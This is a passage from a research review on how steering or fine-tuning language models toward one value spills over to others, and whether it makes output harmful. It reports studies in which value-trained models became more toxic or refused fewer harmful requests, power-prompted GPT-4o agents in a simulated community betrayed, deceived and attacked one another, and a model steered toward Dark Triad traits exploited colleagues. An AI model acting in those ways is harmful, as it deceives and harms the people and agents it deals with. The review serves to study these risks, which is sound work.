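Poole and Jahanbakhsh evaluated activation steering by comparing the answers with a user's priorities among the values relevant to each question. Steering two values at a time raised the rank correlation from 0.13 to 0.34, but the reported results don't show what each vector did to the other values.

Two features of the method favor a fall in opposing values, whether or not the model links them. Each vector comes from the same kind of answer pairs as their fine-tuned adapters, which mostly set the target against values from other higher-order groups. The vector for power over people is therefore roughly

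power − average of values from the other three groups

and adding it pushes directly against those values. The researchers then chose the steering strength and layers with a score that rewarded well-reasoned answers, a rise in the targets and a fall in the opposing values. If someone later finds that these vectors lower benevolence when they raise power, part of the reason will be that the researchers selected settings that did so.

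Jin and colleagues limit spillover in a different way, by steering as little as possible. Their method, ConVA, uses a classifier that estimates how likely it is that the activations express the target value. If the estimate is already above a chosen threshold, ConVA adds nothing. Otherwise it adds just enough of the value direction to reach the threshold:

strength = (score needed − current score) / length of the classifier's weight vector

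where both scores are on the classifier's scale before it converts them to probabilities. Leakage is proportional to strength, so text that needs a smaller push also gets less leakage. But the ratio between the push on the target and the push on another value doesn't change. ConVA reduces unnecessary steering without making the direction any more specific.

A second classifier switches steering off when a prompt is unrelated to the target value. This protects answers to programming questions, for example, but does little to protect values that conflict with the target, because questions that involve one often involve the other. In one test question, a user asks whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if it means neglecting more modern celebrations. Steering stays on because the question is about tradition, but this is also the kind of question where steering toward tradition makes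 the answer give less weight to stimulation or self-direction. Jin and colleagues' two main measures, how often the answer prioritizes the target and how fluent it is, can't detect that change.

Editing individual neurons instead of adding a vector can also change values other than the target. Pan and colleagues cite NeVA, a 2026 method that edits the neurons most relevant to a value, and note that its developers observed such effects. Targeting fewer parts of the model doesn't isolate a value if those parts contribute to several values.

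## Raising power and achievement, and the effect on benevolence and harmful behavior

A company might steer a model toward power or achievement to get an assistant that negotiates harder or pushes a sales team toward its targets. Both values belong to self-enhancement, which lies opposite benevolence and universalism on the Schwartz circle. If the circular prediction is right, the steered model will also give less weight to other people's welfare, which makes the prediction relevant to safety. The change could be large, because the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested for *Value Portrait* generally put benevolence high and power and achievement low.

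The safety worry combines three claims:

- Steering a model toward power lowers its stated benevolence.
- Steering a model toward power makes its output more harmful.
- The output becomes more harmful because benevolence fell.

The claim about the cause matters most in practice. If raising power makes output harmful by lowering benevolence, a developer could raise power safely by keeping benevolence up, but this won't help if power makes output harmful in some other way.

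### Stated benevolence

The clearest evidence of a drop in benevolence comes from GPT-4o. A power prompt lowered its benevolence score by 0.86 points, although an ordinary demographic profile also lowers it by about half that much. An achievement prompt lowered it by only 0.07, less than a typical profile does. Power and achievement are adjacent on the value circle, but in GPT-4o only power seems to conflict with benevolence.

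A broader check does not support the circle. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote one prompt for and one against each of the ten values and gave three models two questionnaires. They calculated how often the other values moved in the direction that human correlations predict. The share was between 0.47 and 0.51, about what would be expected if the values moved at random, though they describe it as high. They used raw scores, so a general rise or fall in all values could be hiding a circular pattern.

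### Training models on value profiles

*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of harm. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, toward 154 different value profiles. In ten profiles, one value had the top rating of 6 and every other value had a 1. In four more, every value in one higher-order group had a 6 and the rest had a 1. The other 140 profiles came from real people in the European Social Survey, with the ten respondents who most resembled each of the 14 extreme profiles.

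The models were trained on about 8,000 arguments labeled with values. Each model first learned to produce arguments that fit its profile, then to predict how strongly it would agree with statements about values. On the 40-item PVQ, the trained models matched their target profiles more closely (average error 0.076) than a model given the profile in its prompt (0.108).

These models can't show whether power lowers benevolence, because the researchers set both. In the extreme power profile, benevolence is at 1 from the start. The models can show which profiles go with harmful output, and the researchers used four tests to find out:

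- RealToxicityPrompts: 3,000 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations
- HolisticBiasR: 17,700 openings about people from groups that others often look down on
- HEx-PHI: 330 harmful requests in 11 categories
- BeaverTails-Evaluation: 700 harmful requests in 14 categories

GPT-4o judged the answers to the harmful requests.

### Which values went with which harms

Choi and colleagues used linear regression to relate each model's value ratings to its share of harmful answers in every category. The coefficients appear to be the change in that share, in percentage points, for each one-point rise in a value's rating. The table lists every link significant at the 5% level. The second column averages the coefficients over the eight HEx-PHI categories that had at least one such link.

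| Value | Average, HEx-PHI | Significantly more harm | Significantly less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +1.79 | Child abuse (+2.35), physical harm (+2.34), political campaigning (+2.16), adult content (+1.80) | |
| Universalism | +1.32 | Political campaigning (+3.12), deception (+2.45) | |
| Self-direction | +1.23 | Adult content (+2.38) | |
| Conformity | +0.60 | Political campaigning (+1.97) | |
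| Tradition | −0.06 | | |
| Benevolence | −0.34 | | |
| Stimulation | −0.72 | Discrimination (+1.05) | Illegal activity (−1.88) |
| Achievement | −0.89 | | Adult content (−1.94), hate speech (−1.17) |
| Security | −1.26 | | Financial advice (−1.78) |
| Power | −1.69 | Hate speech (+1.50), discrimination (+1.29) | Privacy violation (−2.87), child abuse (−2.70), physical harm (−2.38), illegal activity (−2.21), terrorism (−1.50), violence (−1.32) |

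Power had the lowest average harm of any value and universalism the second highest, nearly the reverse of the safety prediction. If harm followed the circle of values, these averages would correlate positively with each value's cosine to power, but the correlation is −0.62. Ten values in random order would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.33, so this is only weak evidence of a reversed pattern. It still counts against the idea that self-enhancement is the dangerous part of the circle. Hedonism was associated with more kinds of harm than power was.

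Higher ratings for power and for achievement both went with less harm in most categories. They differed on hate speech, which increased with power and decreased with achievement. Choi and colleagues suggest that verbal attacks help to assert dominance, while achievement means success by social standards that rule out such attacks. They also list deception among the harms that power reduces, but its coefficient is positive (+0.21) and not significant.

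Many of these links may be noise. Ten values and 25 categories make 250 tests, of which 21 were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about 12 or 13. Three were significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce 2.5. The results also differ between the two sets of requests. Both include adult content, child abuse and privacy violation as categories, but the significant links to these categories appeared only in HEx-PHI. The link between power and hate speech appeared only in BeaverTails-Evaluation, although HEx-PHI has a category that combines hate, harassment and violence.

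The training text could account for some of the remaining links. Choi and colleagues found that many of the arguments labeled with power call for preventing violence. A model trained on them may answer violent requests less harmfully because it learned to oppose violence, rather than because of power itself. The arguments for stimulation include a debate about entrapment in which both sides are strict about crime, which could explain why stimulation was associated with fewer harmful answers about illegal activity.

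### The comparison with neutral training text

Earlier work that Choi and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training text is harmless. Therefore, only harm beyond what training on neutral text causes can be attributed to the values.

Choi and colleagues trained four comparison models, two on general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), one on grammar correction and one on dialogue summaries. The table shows how often at least one of ten continuations was toxic and how often a continuation described a person negatively.

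| Training | Toxic continuation | Negative description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| None, value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Alpaca | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Dolly | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profiles (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

On toxicity, the value-trained models did at least 13 points worse than every alternative. On negative descriptions, the conclusion depends on which neutral text is used for comparison. The value-trained models did about 7 points worse than the grammar model but 4 points better than the summary model. Without any comparison, the 11-point increase would have looked like an effect of values.

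The toxicity result isn't evidence about power either, because it is an average over all 154 profiles, including those that put benevolence or universalism first, and Choi and colleagues don't break it down by value. The arguments themselves weren't toxic, with only five of the more than 8,000 samples scoring above 50% on an automatic toxicity measure and none above 70%. But they are opinions on controversial subjects, while the comparison texts are mostly instructions, corrections and summaries. The comparison models may also write shorter continuations, which have fewer chances to be toxic. In one published example, three of them finished the sentence in three words, while a value-trained model went on for several sentences and swore.

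A better control would assign the same arguments to profiles at random. The regression comes close to this because all 154 models went through the same kind of training. In that regression, power was associated with less harm in most categories.

The increase may also depend on the model. The researchers repeated the test of negative descriptions, using 56 profiles, on two Gemma 3 models. Training on values raised the rate from 6.8% to 19.6% in the model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the model with 27 billion.

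None of these results show whether training on values weakens safety training, because the original Llama-2 seems to have had weak safeguards to begin with. In three HEx-PHI categories, its answers to direct requests averaged between 3.5 and 4.3 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Models trained toward the value most strongly linked to each of those harms scored slightly lower, between 3.4 and 4.1.

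The experiments by Arora and colleagues are more informative about assistants that do have safety training. The researchers gave their models 500 harmful requests and compared refusals with those of the original models. Averaged over all eight models, refusals rose with empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell with deception, violence and, most of all, creativity. There was no control trained on neutral text, but a general weakening of safety training can't explain why some values raised refusals and others lowered them. However, the training sets differed greatly in size, with about 100 times as many pairs for empathy as for violence, and the models also received a prompt naming the value.

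Their 15 values don't include power or achievement, but they do include creativity, which belongs to self-direction in Schwartz's scheme. Self-direction also had a positive coefficient in all 12 categories that Choi and colleagues chart. So two studies with different models and training methods each give more reason to watch self-direction than self-enhancement.

### Telling a model to disregard a value

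Choi and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to tell the model that it may hold a certain value but should disregard it in this context. They tested this on the strongest positive links between values and three kinds of harm, and compared it with a general instruction to be safe. Each cell shows the harmfulness score of the value-trained models, then that of the original Llama-2.

| Harm (value to disregard) | No added prompt | Safety prompt | Value prompt | Both |
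|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.10 / 4.31 | 2.87 / 3.95 | 2.45 / 3.96 | 2.43 / 3.81 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.43 / 3.51 | 2.91 / 3.34 | 2.69 / 3.39 | 2.54 / 3.09 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.50 / 3.94 | 2.87 / 3.51 | 2.65 / 3.55 | 2.30 / 3.33 |

In the value-trained models, the value prompt worked better than the safety prompt every time. The share of adult-content answers that received the worst possible score fell from 56% to 13%. In three newer models without value training (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), the value prompt usually helped too, but the safety prompt worked better in seven of nine comparisons.

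The researchers see this as support for the links between values and harms. To establish those links, they would also have to tell the models to disregard a value unrelated to the harm, such as tradition for adult content. Any instruction to set a value aside "in this particular context" suggests that the request calls for care, and that suggestion alone could produce the improvement. The instruction also worked on models never trained toward the value it named, which fits this explanation. The experiment did not test power or achievement.

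### Power among competing agents

Besides answering harmful requests, a model steered toward power might act against others without being asked to. The evidence that steering toward power leads to harmful behavior is stronger for these unprompted actions.

Zhang and colleagues placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community with three factories. Each agent starts with enough resources for about a week and uses about one unit a day. It can work, explore, give resources away or attack another agent, and a successful attack eliminates the victim and transfers its resources. Food is scarce by design. If the agents split evenly among the factories, the production formula gives about 17 units a day, but the 25 agents need about 25.

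The researchers then gave the agents a prompt for or against one value and had GPT-5 look for seven behaviors in the logs. The power prompt correlated with both betrayal and deception at 0.87. These correlations measure how consistently the behaviors went with the prompt, but not how much more common they became. In communities where every agent had the power prompt, an index of cooperation minus betrayal was 0.7, compared with 0.9 without a value prompt. Fewer agents stayed in contact with one another, and output per agent rose.

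Surprisingly, the power prompt also correlated with cooperation, at 0.67. One reason may be that agents also cooperate to harm others. In an example message, one agent invites another to join an attack.

The prompt's wording is a serious weakness. It describes power partly as the belief that strength determines respect and survival, which in this game comes close to recommending attacks. Agents given only Schwartz's definition might have behaved better. The follow-up experiments also covered only benevolence, tradition and power, so they provide little evidence about whether achievement has similar effects.

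Antisocial behaviors don't always increase together. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) describes a model steered toward the Dark Triad, the personality traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Steering increased exploitation, grandiosity and aggression. The model's score for taking credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4, but its scores for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1. Deception didn't increase in a separate game either, and the model's answers to five trolley-type dilemmas didn't change. Testing a power-steered model only for lying might therefore miss exploitation.

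### Lowering power and raising benevolence

If power and benevolence are opposites, lowering power should increase a model's benevolence. In Zhang and colleagues' communities, the prompt against power correlated with betrayal at −0.87 and with deception at −0.97. But that prompt also includes instructions to value equality, fairness and mutual respect, which belong to universalism, so we can't tell whether lower power was responsible for these correlations. Chen and Shen also lowered power, but they don't report how much benevolence changed on average.

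Lowering power also made communities more fragile, even though their members betrayed one another less. The researchers estimated the gap between the population at which a community settled and the tipping point below which it tended to die out. The gap was 19.0 agents without a value prompt and 11.2 with the prompt against power. With the prompt against benevolence, it was only 5.4, and the communities quickly collapsed. That prompt tells agents to pursue their own advantage, so it raises selfishness as well as lowering benevolence.

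Raising benevolence or something close to it has mostly had good effects:

- In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model toward altruism made it share more money in three games, including the Dictator game, where the other player can't refuse or retaliate.
- In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could send messages. Steering toward agreeableness, a personality trait that correlates negatively with power in people, cut the median rate of lying from 0.70 to 0.00 against an altruistic opponent and 0.10 against a selfish one.
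- When both players were agreeable, they served 60% fewer years in prison between them. But agreeable players also did worst on their own sentences.

These effects aren't symmetric. Weak steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers in two of the games. At high strengths in either direction, the model's stated reasons no longer matched its choices and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the extra generosity probably came from damage to the model.

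Benevolence can also cause problems. In the simulated communities, the benevolence prompt had a 0.79 correlation with flattering and overly agreeable behavior, and average output per agent dropped slightly. In Choi and colleagues' models, benevolence had no significant link to any category of harm, so raising it would probably have done little to make those models refuse harmful requests.

### Whether lower benevolence causes the harm

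The effect of power on harm can be split into two parts:

change in harm = direct effect of power + (change in benevolence × effect of benevolence on harm)

For power to do harm by lowering benevolence, lower benevolence must substantially increase harmful answers. Choi and colleagues' coefficients suggest that it increases them very little. If the circular model of values is right, raising power by one point lowers benevolence by about 0.8 points. Benevolence has an average coefficient of −0.34, so this drop would add about 0.3 percentage points of harmful answers, while power's own coefficient of −1.69 corresponds to a decrease of 1.69 percentage points. This calculation treats both coefficients as causal effects from a single regression with all ten values, and Choi and colleagues don't state that they ran it that way. If they tested each value separately, power's coefficient already includes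 any effect through benevolence, and it is still negative.

Harm can also increase without a rise in the target value. Arora and colleagues' models trained for violence or deception refused fewer harmful requests, yet these values appeared in fewer than 10% of their answers to political prompts. In 64% of the violence pairs and 62% of the deception pairs, training rewarded an answer that the original data marked as worse. Some of the data came from a safety dataset, so some of those answers were probably unsafe. Rewarding them could lower refusals directly, without changing the model's values.

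*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) covers power-seeking as one of three traits, and its title also challenges the causal claim. If developers can remove the safety cost while keeping the power-seeking, harmful output isn't an unavoidable result of raising power. The study's judge model rates willingness to gain power or influence from 0 to 10, whether or not the motive is altruistic, so a model could score high on power-seeking and still be benevolent.

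Benevolence may matter more in the agent experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent with the prompt against benevolence that picked out a weaker agent and sent it misleading messages before attacking. To test whether a power prompt also causes harm by lowering benevolence, researchers could run communities of agents with a power prompt, a benevolence prompt, both, or neither. If agents with both prompts betrayed one another as rarely as agents with only the benevolence prompt, keeping benevolence high would be enough to prevent the harm. If they betrayed one another as often as agents with only the power prompt, and a questionnaire confirmed that their benevolence had stayed high, the harm would have to have a cause other than reduced benevolence.

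## Spillover among moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain why people disagree about right and wrong, sorts moral concerns into two groups instead of arranging them in a circle, as Schwartz does with values. It predicts which concerns will rise together when a model is steered toward one of them, but not which will fall.

### What the theory predicts

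The original theory has five foundations:

- care: protecting vulnerable people and disliking others' pain
- fairness: reciprocity, justice and the detection of cheating
- loyalty: commitment to one's own group
- authority: respect for hierarchy and legitimate leaders
- purity, or sanctity: avoidance of what seems degrading or contaminating

Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individual people. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. A revised version of the theory has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewards that match contributions).

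Researchers disagree about how to classify proportionality. Abootorabi and colleagues count it as a binding foundation, while Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, average it with equality to get a single fairness score.

Foundations in the same group should move together. But moral foundations theory doesn't arrange the foundations by angle or pair them as opposites, so it doesn't imply that loyalty falls when care rises. Human data don't imply it either. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports correlations for 1,282 Norwegians who took the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. The six correlations between care or fairness and a binding foundation were weaker,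 from 0.08 to 0.37, but all were positive.

Mean-centering these scores would make the two groups look opposed, because all six correlations between them would become negative, ranging from −0.44 to −0.60. Part of this opposition would come from the centering itself, since the correlations among five unrelated foundations would average −0.25 after centering.

### Whether the directions form two groups

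Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether directions for the six foundations fall into the two groups. They started from Reddit posts that at least three trained annotators had all labeled with the same single foundation. From these they made 200 pairs of contrasting answers per foundation, or 1,200 in total. The single labels avoid the overlap that affects their Schwartz data.

Six foundations form 15 pairs. Seven of them are within a group (care with equality, and six binding pairs), and eight are between groups. The score is

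separation = average cosine within groups − average cosine between groups

| Directions | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| From activation differences | 0.050 to 0.097 | 0.038 to 0.104 |
| Optimized for the output | −0.029 to 0.011 | −0.028 to 0.027 |

As with Schwartz's values, the methods based on activation differences recovered some of the expected structure, and the optimized methods recovered almost none. But the separation is small, and it mostly tests the binding group, which supplies six of the seven within-group pairs. Shuffling the foundation names also cannot give a *p*-value below 0.067, because there are only 15 ways to choose which two foundations are individualizing.

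Yu and colleagues found a different grouping in seven base models and seven instruction-tuned ones. They built directions from about 200 short scenarios per foundation. For each pair of foundations, they measured the distance, in standard deviations, between Reddit posts about the two along the direction that contrasts them. Loyalty and authority were close in every model (0.06 to 0.27). But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and purity was far from the other foundations in 12. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, purity was 0.82 from authority, while loyalty was 0.07 from it.

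Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and alignment both reward compliance, and that this draws fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Instruction tuning can't be the main cause, because in six of the seven base models, fairness was also closer to authority. A short distance between two foundations may also mean that a direction worked poorly on Reddit posts, rather than that the model treats the foundations as similar.

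The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. If the fairness scenarios are mostly about cheating, they are closer to proportionality than to equality, and Abootorabi and colleagues count proportionality as binding. Yu and colleagues also cite cross-cultural research in which the two groups of foundations don't appear in every society, so a model that lacks them may still resemble people.

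Neither result shows what happens to the other foundations when a model is steered toward one.

### Prompting for a foundation

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues made an early attempt to steer GPT-3 toward single moral foundations. They tried several prompts for each foundation and kept the one that raised its score most relative to the other foundations. This selection favors prompts that lower the other scores, so it partly explains any fall in them.

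The chosen prompts also changed how much GPT-3 gave when asked to donate to the charity Save the Children. Unexpectedly, it gave 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt, so a model that scores high on care in a questionnaire won't necessarily act more generously.

Andersen and Dichas used prompts describing a person who holds either all the individualizing foundations or all the binding ones. They measured how far each group's average score moved between the two kinds of prompt, then added the two shifts. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. For Gemma 4, that averages about 16 points per group, on a scale from 6 to 36.

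These large shifts aren't evidence of spillover, because the model is following its prompts. The individualizing prompt describes someone who always puts the individual before rules and group interests, so lower loyalty is an expected result. The binding prompt describes someone who puts the community before individual wishes.

Prompts that name no foundation can also change the scores. When Andersen and Dichas told the models to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, a measure of the models' distance from the Norwegian average fell by between 44% and 77%. A study of single foundations therefore needs a control persona, like the one used with the value prompts for GPT-4o.

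Some foundations may be hard to change. Kim and colleagues also prompted their ten models toward moral foundations, and several moral items barely moved in either direction.

Nobody seems to have published a full transfer matrix for prompts that name a single foundation or for models fine-tuned on one foundation at a time.

### Adding a loyalty vector

Andersen and Dichas provide the most direct evidence on spillover, from experiments with activation steering. They made a loyalty vector by subtracting the activations for a Norwegian sentence about betrayal from those for one about loyalty, then added five times that vector at layer 15. They made vectors for the individualizing and binding groups the same way. The table shows Gemma 4's unsteered scores and how each vector changed them.

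| Foundation | Unsteered | Loyalty added | Loyalty subtracted | Individualizing added | Binding added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | −7.7 | −4.8 | −6.1 | −17.6 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | −7.8 | −5.0 | −1.8 | −11.8 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +6.5 | −2.1 |
| Authority | 22.1 | +8.4 | +3.3 | +8.4 | −0.6 |
| Purity | 24.7 | +5.9 | +1.6 | +6.9 | −1.5 |

Adding the loyalty vector raised all three binding foundations and lowered both individualizing ones, which seems to confirm the two groups. The human data show no comparable fall. Norwegians who score 5.7 points higher on loyalty score about 1.9 points higher on care, on average.

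The other columns suggest that much of this was a flattening of the scores. Subtracting the loyalty vector also lowered care and fairness and raised the binding foundations. Adding the individualizing vector did the same, though it should have done the opposite. Adding the binding vector lowered all five foundations, including the three it was meant to raise. With the loyalty vector, the average of the five scores hardly changed (28.1 to 29.0), but the gap between the highest and lowest shrank from 12.6 points to 3.7.

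Taking half the difference between the two loyalty columns removes the changes that occur in both directions. It leaves an increase of 2.1 to 2.6 points for each binding foundation and a decrease of about 1.4 points for care and fairness. So some of the group pattern depends on the direction of steering. But authority rose slightly more than loyalty, which means the vector was steering toward the binding group as a whole.

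This result comes from one vector, built from one pair of sentences, in one model. On the two Qwen3 models, the same loyalty vector left all five foundations within 0.13 points of one another, so the models no longer distinguished between them. Andersen and Dichas had chosen the steering strength on another model, NorMistral-7B, which failed their check for attention to the questions. Averaging over many sentence pairs and setting the strength separately for each model would make a fairer test.

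Yu and colleagues had much better vectors. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the target foundation's score rose steadily as they added more of its vector and fell as they subtracted it. However, they report scores only for the target foundation. Scoring the other four in the same runs would give a transfer matrix for each of the 14 models.

It would be best to compare those matrices with the human correlations rather than with the two groups. The five foundation names can be assigned in 120 ways, so a test that shuffles them could give a *p*-value as low as 0.008. With the two-group split, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.10.

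### Effects on Schwartz's values

In people, care and fairness tend to go with universalism and benevolence, while the binding foundations go with tradition and conformity. Yu and colleagues tested whether steering models' moral foundations would change their Schwartz values in the same pattern. They steered the 14 models along a direction from authority to care, then gave them the 21-item PVQ.

The researchers expected universalism, benevolence and the self-transcendence average to rise, and tradition, conformity and the conservation average to fall. The change was in the expected direction in 76% of the 84 cases. All six measures moved as expected in eight models, and none did in the base version of Mistral 7B. The effects were small, and no value moved by more than about a quarter of a point at the strongest setting.

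The fall in tradition and conformity doesn't show that they conflict with care. The direction is care minus authority, so it steers the model away from authority as well as toward care. Authority and conformity both involve obedience, so a model steered away from authority would probably score lower on conformity even if care had no effect on either.

Schwartz's theory doesn't predict this fall in conformity when benevolence rises. Conformity is next to benevolence on the circle, so the two should rise together, as they did in GPT-4o under the benevolence prompt. Power and achievement, the values opposite benevolence, have no counterparts among the moral foundations, which may be why the foundations form groups but have no clear opposites.

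### Political stereotypes

Spillover among foundations may also occur because models have learned what liberals and conservatives are supposed to believe. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* describes a widely replicated pattern in which liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than the binding foundations, while conservatives value all five about equally. If a model associates loyalty with conservatives, steering it toward loyalty might also raise authority and purity.

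There is little evidence so far that models rely on political stereotypes. If they did, steering them from authority toward care should make them describe themselves as more liberal. Only four of the 14 models Yu and colleagues tested did so, while four hardly changed and six became slightly more conservative. Yu and colleagues suggest that training discourages assistants from taking political positions, but that can't explain why four of the seven base models became more conservative. However, the measure was a single question, so it may be noisy.

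The distances between foundations don't match the stereotype either. In most of the models, purity was far from both loyalty and authority, whereas the stereotype would group the three together.

Steering Gemma 4 toward loyalty more likely disrupted its answers in general than shifted them politically. The resulting profile was nearly flat, which resembles a conservative one, but steering the model away from loyalty also flattened its profile, as did steering it toward the individualizing foundations.

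In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, GPT-3, an older model, gave right-leaning answers on the moral foundations whether it described itself as liberal or conservative. The paper suggests this may be because internet training text leans conservative, but that is hard to test without access to the text.

A better test would hold political identity constant. Researchers could prompt a model to answer as a liberal who values loyalty, then compare its answers with those it gives when prompted only to answer as a liberal. If authority and purity still rose, political identity alone couldn't explain the spillover. Researchers could then check whether, among people who support the same party, those who value loyalty more also value authority and purity more. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) uses suitable data,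 with questionnaire answers from 919 people of known party affiliation.

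## Whether circular spillover shows coherent values, and when it is a hazard

When steering raises both loyalty and authority, the model may only be imitating a typical conservative. The same doubt applies to Schwartz's circle of values: if a prompt for power also raises achievement and lowers benevolence, the links could come from the model's own priorities, its knowledge of ambitious people, or the way people write about wealth and success.

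### Three explanations of a circular pattern

The value-system explanation is that a model has priorities that constrain one another, so giving more weight to power leaves less for other people's welfare. The role-play explanation is that the model has learned which values go together in people and plays a person who holds the value in the prompt. The text explanation is that sentences about wealth and ambition resemble each other and often appear together, so a questionnaire or steering vector made from them will link the two values even if the model has no priorities and plays no character.

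The explanations make different predictions, but more than one may be right, since a model could learn a pattern from text and then use it in its own choices.

| | Value system | Role-play | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the circle is clearest | In the assistant's ordinary answers and actions | Under prompts that describe a person | In text itself, and in models trained only on text |
| Raising a value by an unusual method | Other values still change | Other values change only if the method evokes a kind of person | Other values change only if the method relies on text about the value |
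| Playing a character with an unusual mix of values | The model struggles to keep up the mix | The model plays the character | The model drifts toward common mixes |

### A circle from wording alone

The best support for the text explanation comes from an experiment in which no model answered any questions. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* compares embeddings of the PVQ-RR items with human answers. Across the 171 pairs of values, similarity in the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with similarity in the human answers.

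The map made from the embeddings was also roughly circular. After rotation, it matched the human map with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82 on the two dimensions. Only three of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups fell below 0.85 on either dimension. Wording alone therefore produces a recognizable circle, but it matches the human map less closely than almost any cultural group's map does.

Wording explains opposition between values less well. Similarities between opposing values were negative only after the researchers subtracted the average embedding from each item. Like mean-centering scores, that step forces some similarities below zero, so the only informative result is which pairs are negative. Wording can explain why benevolence falls relative to other values when power rises, but not why its raw score would fall. The GPT-4o results from *Value Portrait* don't show whether the raw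 score falls, because they are mean-centered.

The embedding model's training data may also have included the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory. The researchers doubt this matters much, since they never told the model what they were looking for, but newly written items would be a cleaner test.

When psychologists ask people to sort values by similarity, instead of rating their own priorities, the results still broadly match Schwartz's circular model. A circular pattern of answers is therefore weak evidence that the respondent holds the values, because understanding the words is enough to produce one.

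Some of the overlap between values is in the test items themselves. In Han and colleagues' data for *Value Portrait*, each item of the 21-item PVQ correlated with an average of 2.62 of the ten values. They interpret this as reflecting how values work in real life, which is reasonable for a questionnaire. But in a test of spillover, a model that changes its answer to one item can appear to have changed several values.

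### What the steering results support

Instruction tuning is supposed to give an assistant settled priorities. If the circle reflected those priorities, tuning should preserve or strengthen it. But the circle weakened in Qwen3.5-9B, the only model Abootorabi and colleagues compared before and after tuning. The other two explanations predict this, because tuning moves a model away from imitating human writing.

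A model could still have settled values that don't form a circle. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They scored about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on the same values. Most of the models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the people of any country. The researchers conclude that models have a value system of their own, with a narrow and idealized core.

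The distance from every country is good evidence that the answers aren't random. The low variation is weaker evidence, because each model is a single respondent sampled many times, and one person would also vary less than a whole country. Which values make up the core also seems to depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues place the leading commercial models closest to a human type that is high in stimulation, power and self-direction, whereas the models in *Value Portrait* generally score low on power.

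A stable set of priorities also does not show that the priorities constrain one another. Data from 106 models would allow a direct test. If models that score higher on power score lower on benevolence, and so on around the circle, then models differ from one another as people do. The test would have to group related models, because many share a developer or training data.

The optimized steering methods raised the target value with little or no circular spillover. This seems to count against the value-system explanation, because if values constrained one another, raising one by any method should move the rest. But Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that these methods exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, the value itself never rose, and the results don't show whether raising it would move the others. Researchers could check whether the same vectors also raise the target value in free text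 and in actions. The text explanation accounts for the difference between methods more simply, because averaging activations over texts about security captures whatever else those texts express, while optimizing a vector for one answer doesn't.

Spillover can also be consistent without being human-like. Kang and colleagues amplified single features inside two small models and recorded the share of invented roles in which each value rose, fell or stayed the same. These shares were similar in new roles with new questions, with average similarity per feature ranging from 0.66 to 0.94 in Gemma 2B and from 0.82 to 0.99 in Llama 3 8B. Shares can't be negative, so even unrelated patterns would look fairly similar, but the features also seldom raised a value in some roles and lowered it in others. GPT-4o's graph based on Schwartz's theory failed to predict which values would change, so a model's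 values may be linked in a stable way that differs from the theory.

Rozen and colleagues found a much clearer circle of values with value prompts than with plain prompts, and role-play best explains why. Part of the gap arises because responses to plain prompts lacked variation, but in most models value prompts also produced a clearer circle than names and demographic details did.

A result from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* fits this explanation less well. Han and colleagues found a loose circle in the component shared by prompted and unprompted value directions, but none in the difference between them. If the circle appeared only when a model played a role, it should have been in that difference, which is what the prompt adds. The model must therefore have some of the pattern available without a prompt, which is compatible with either learned associations or values of its own.

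Role-play best explains the prompting results, and associations in text best explain the vector results. No result so far requires the value-system explanation, though none rules it out. A useful experiment would be to describe an invented society in which people gain status only by protecting strangers, then prompt a model to play a member who values power. If universalism rose, the usual opposition between the two values would depend on the model's picture of people. If universalism still fell, the opposition would have to come from the model's own priorities or from strong habits of association.

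### Stated values and actions

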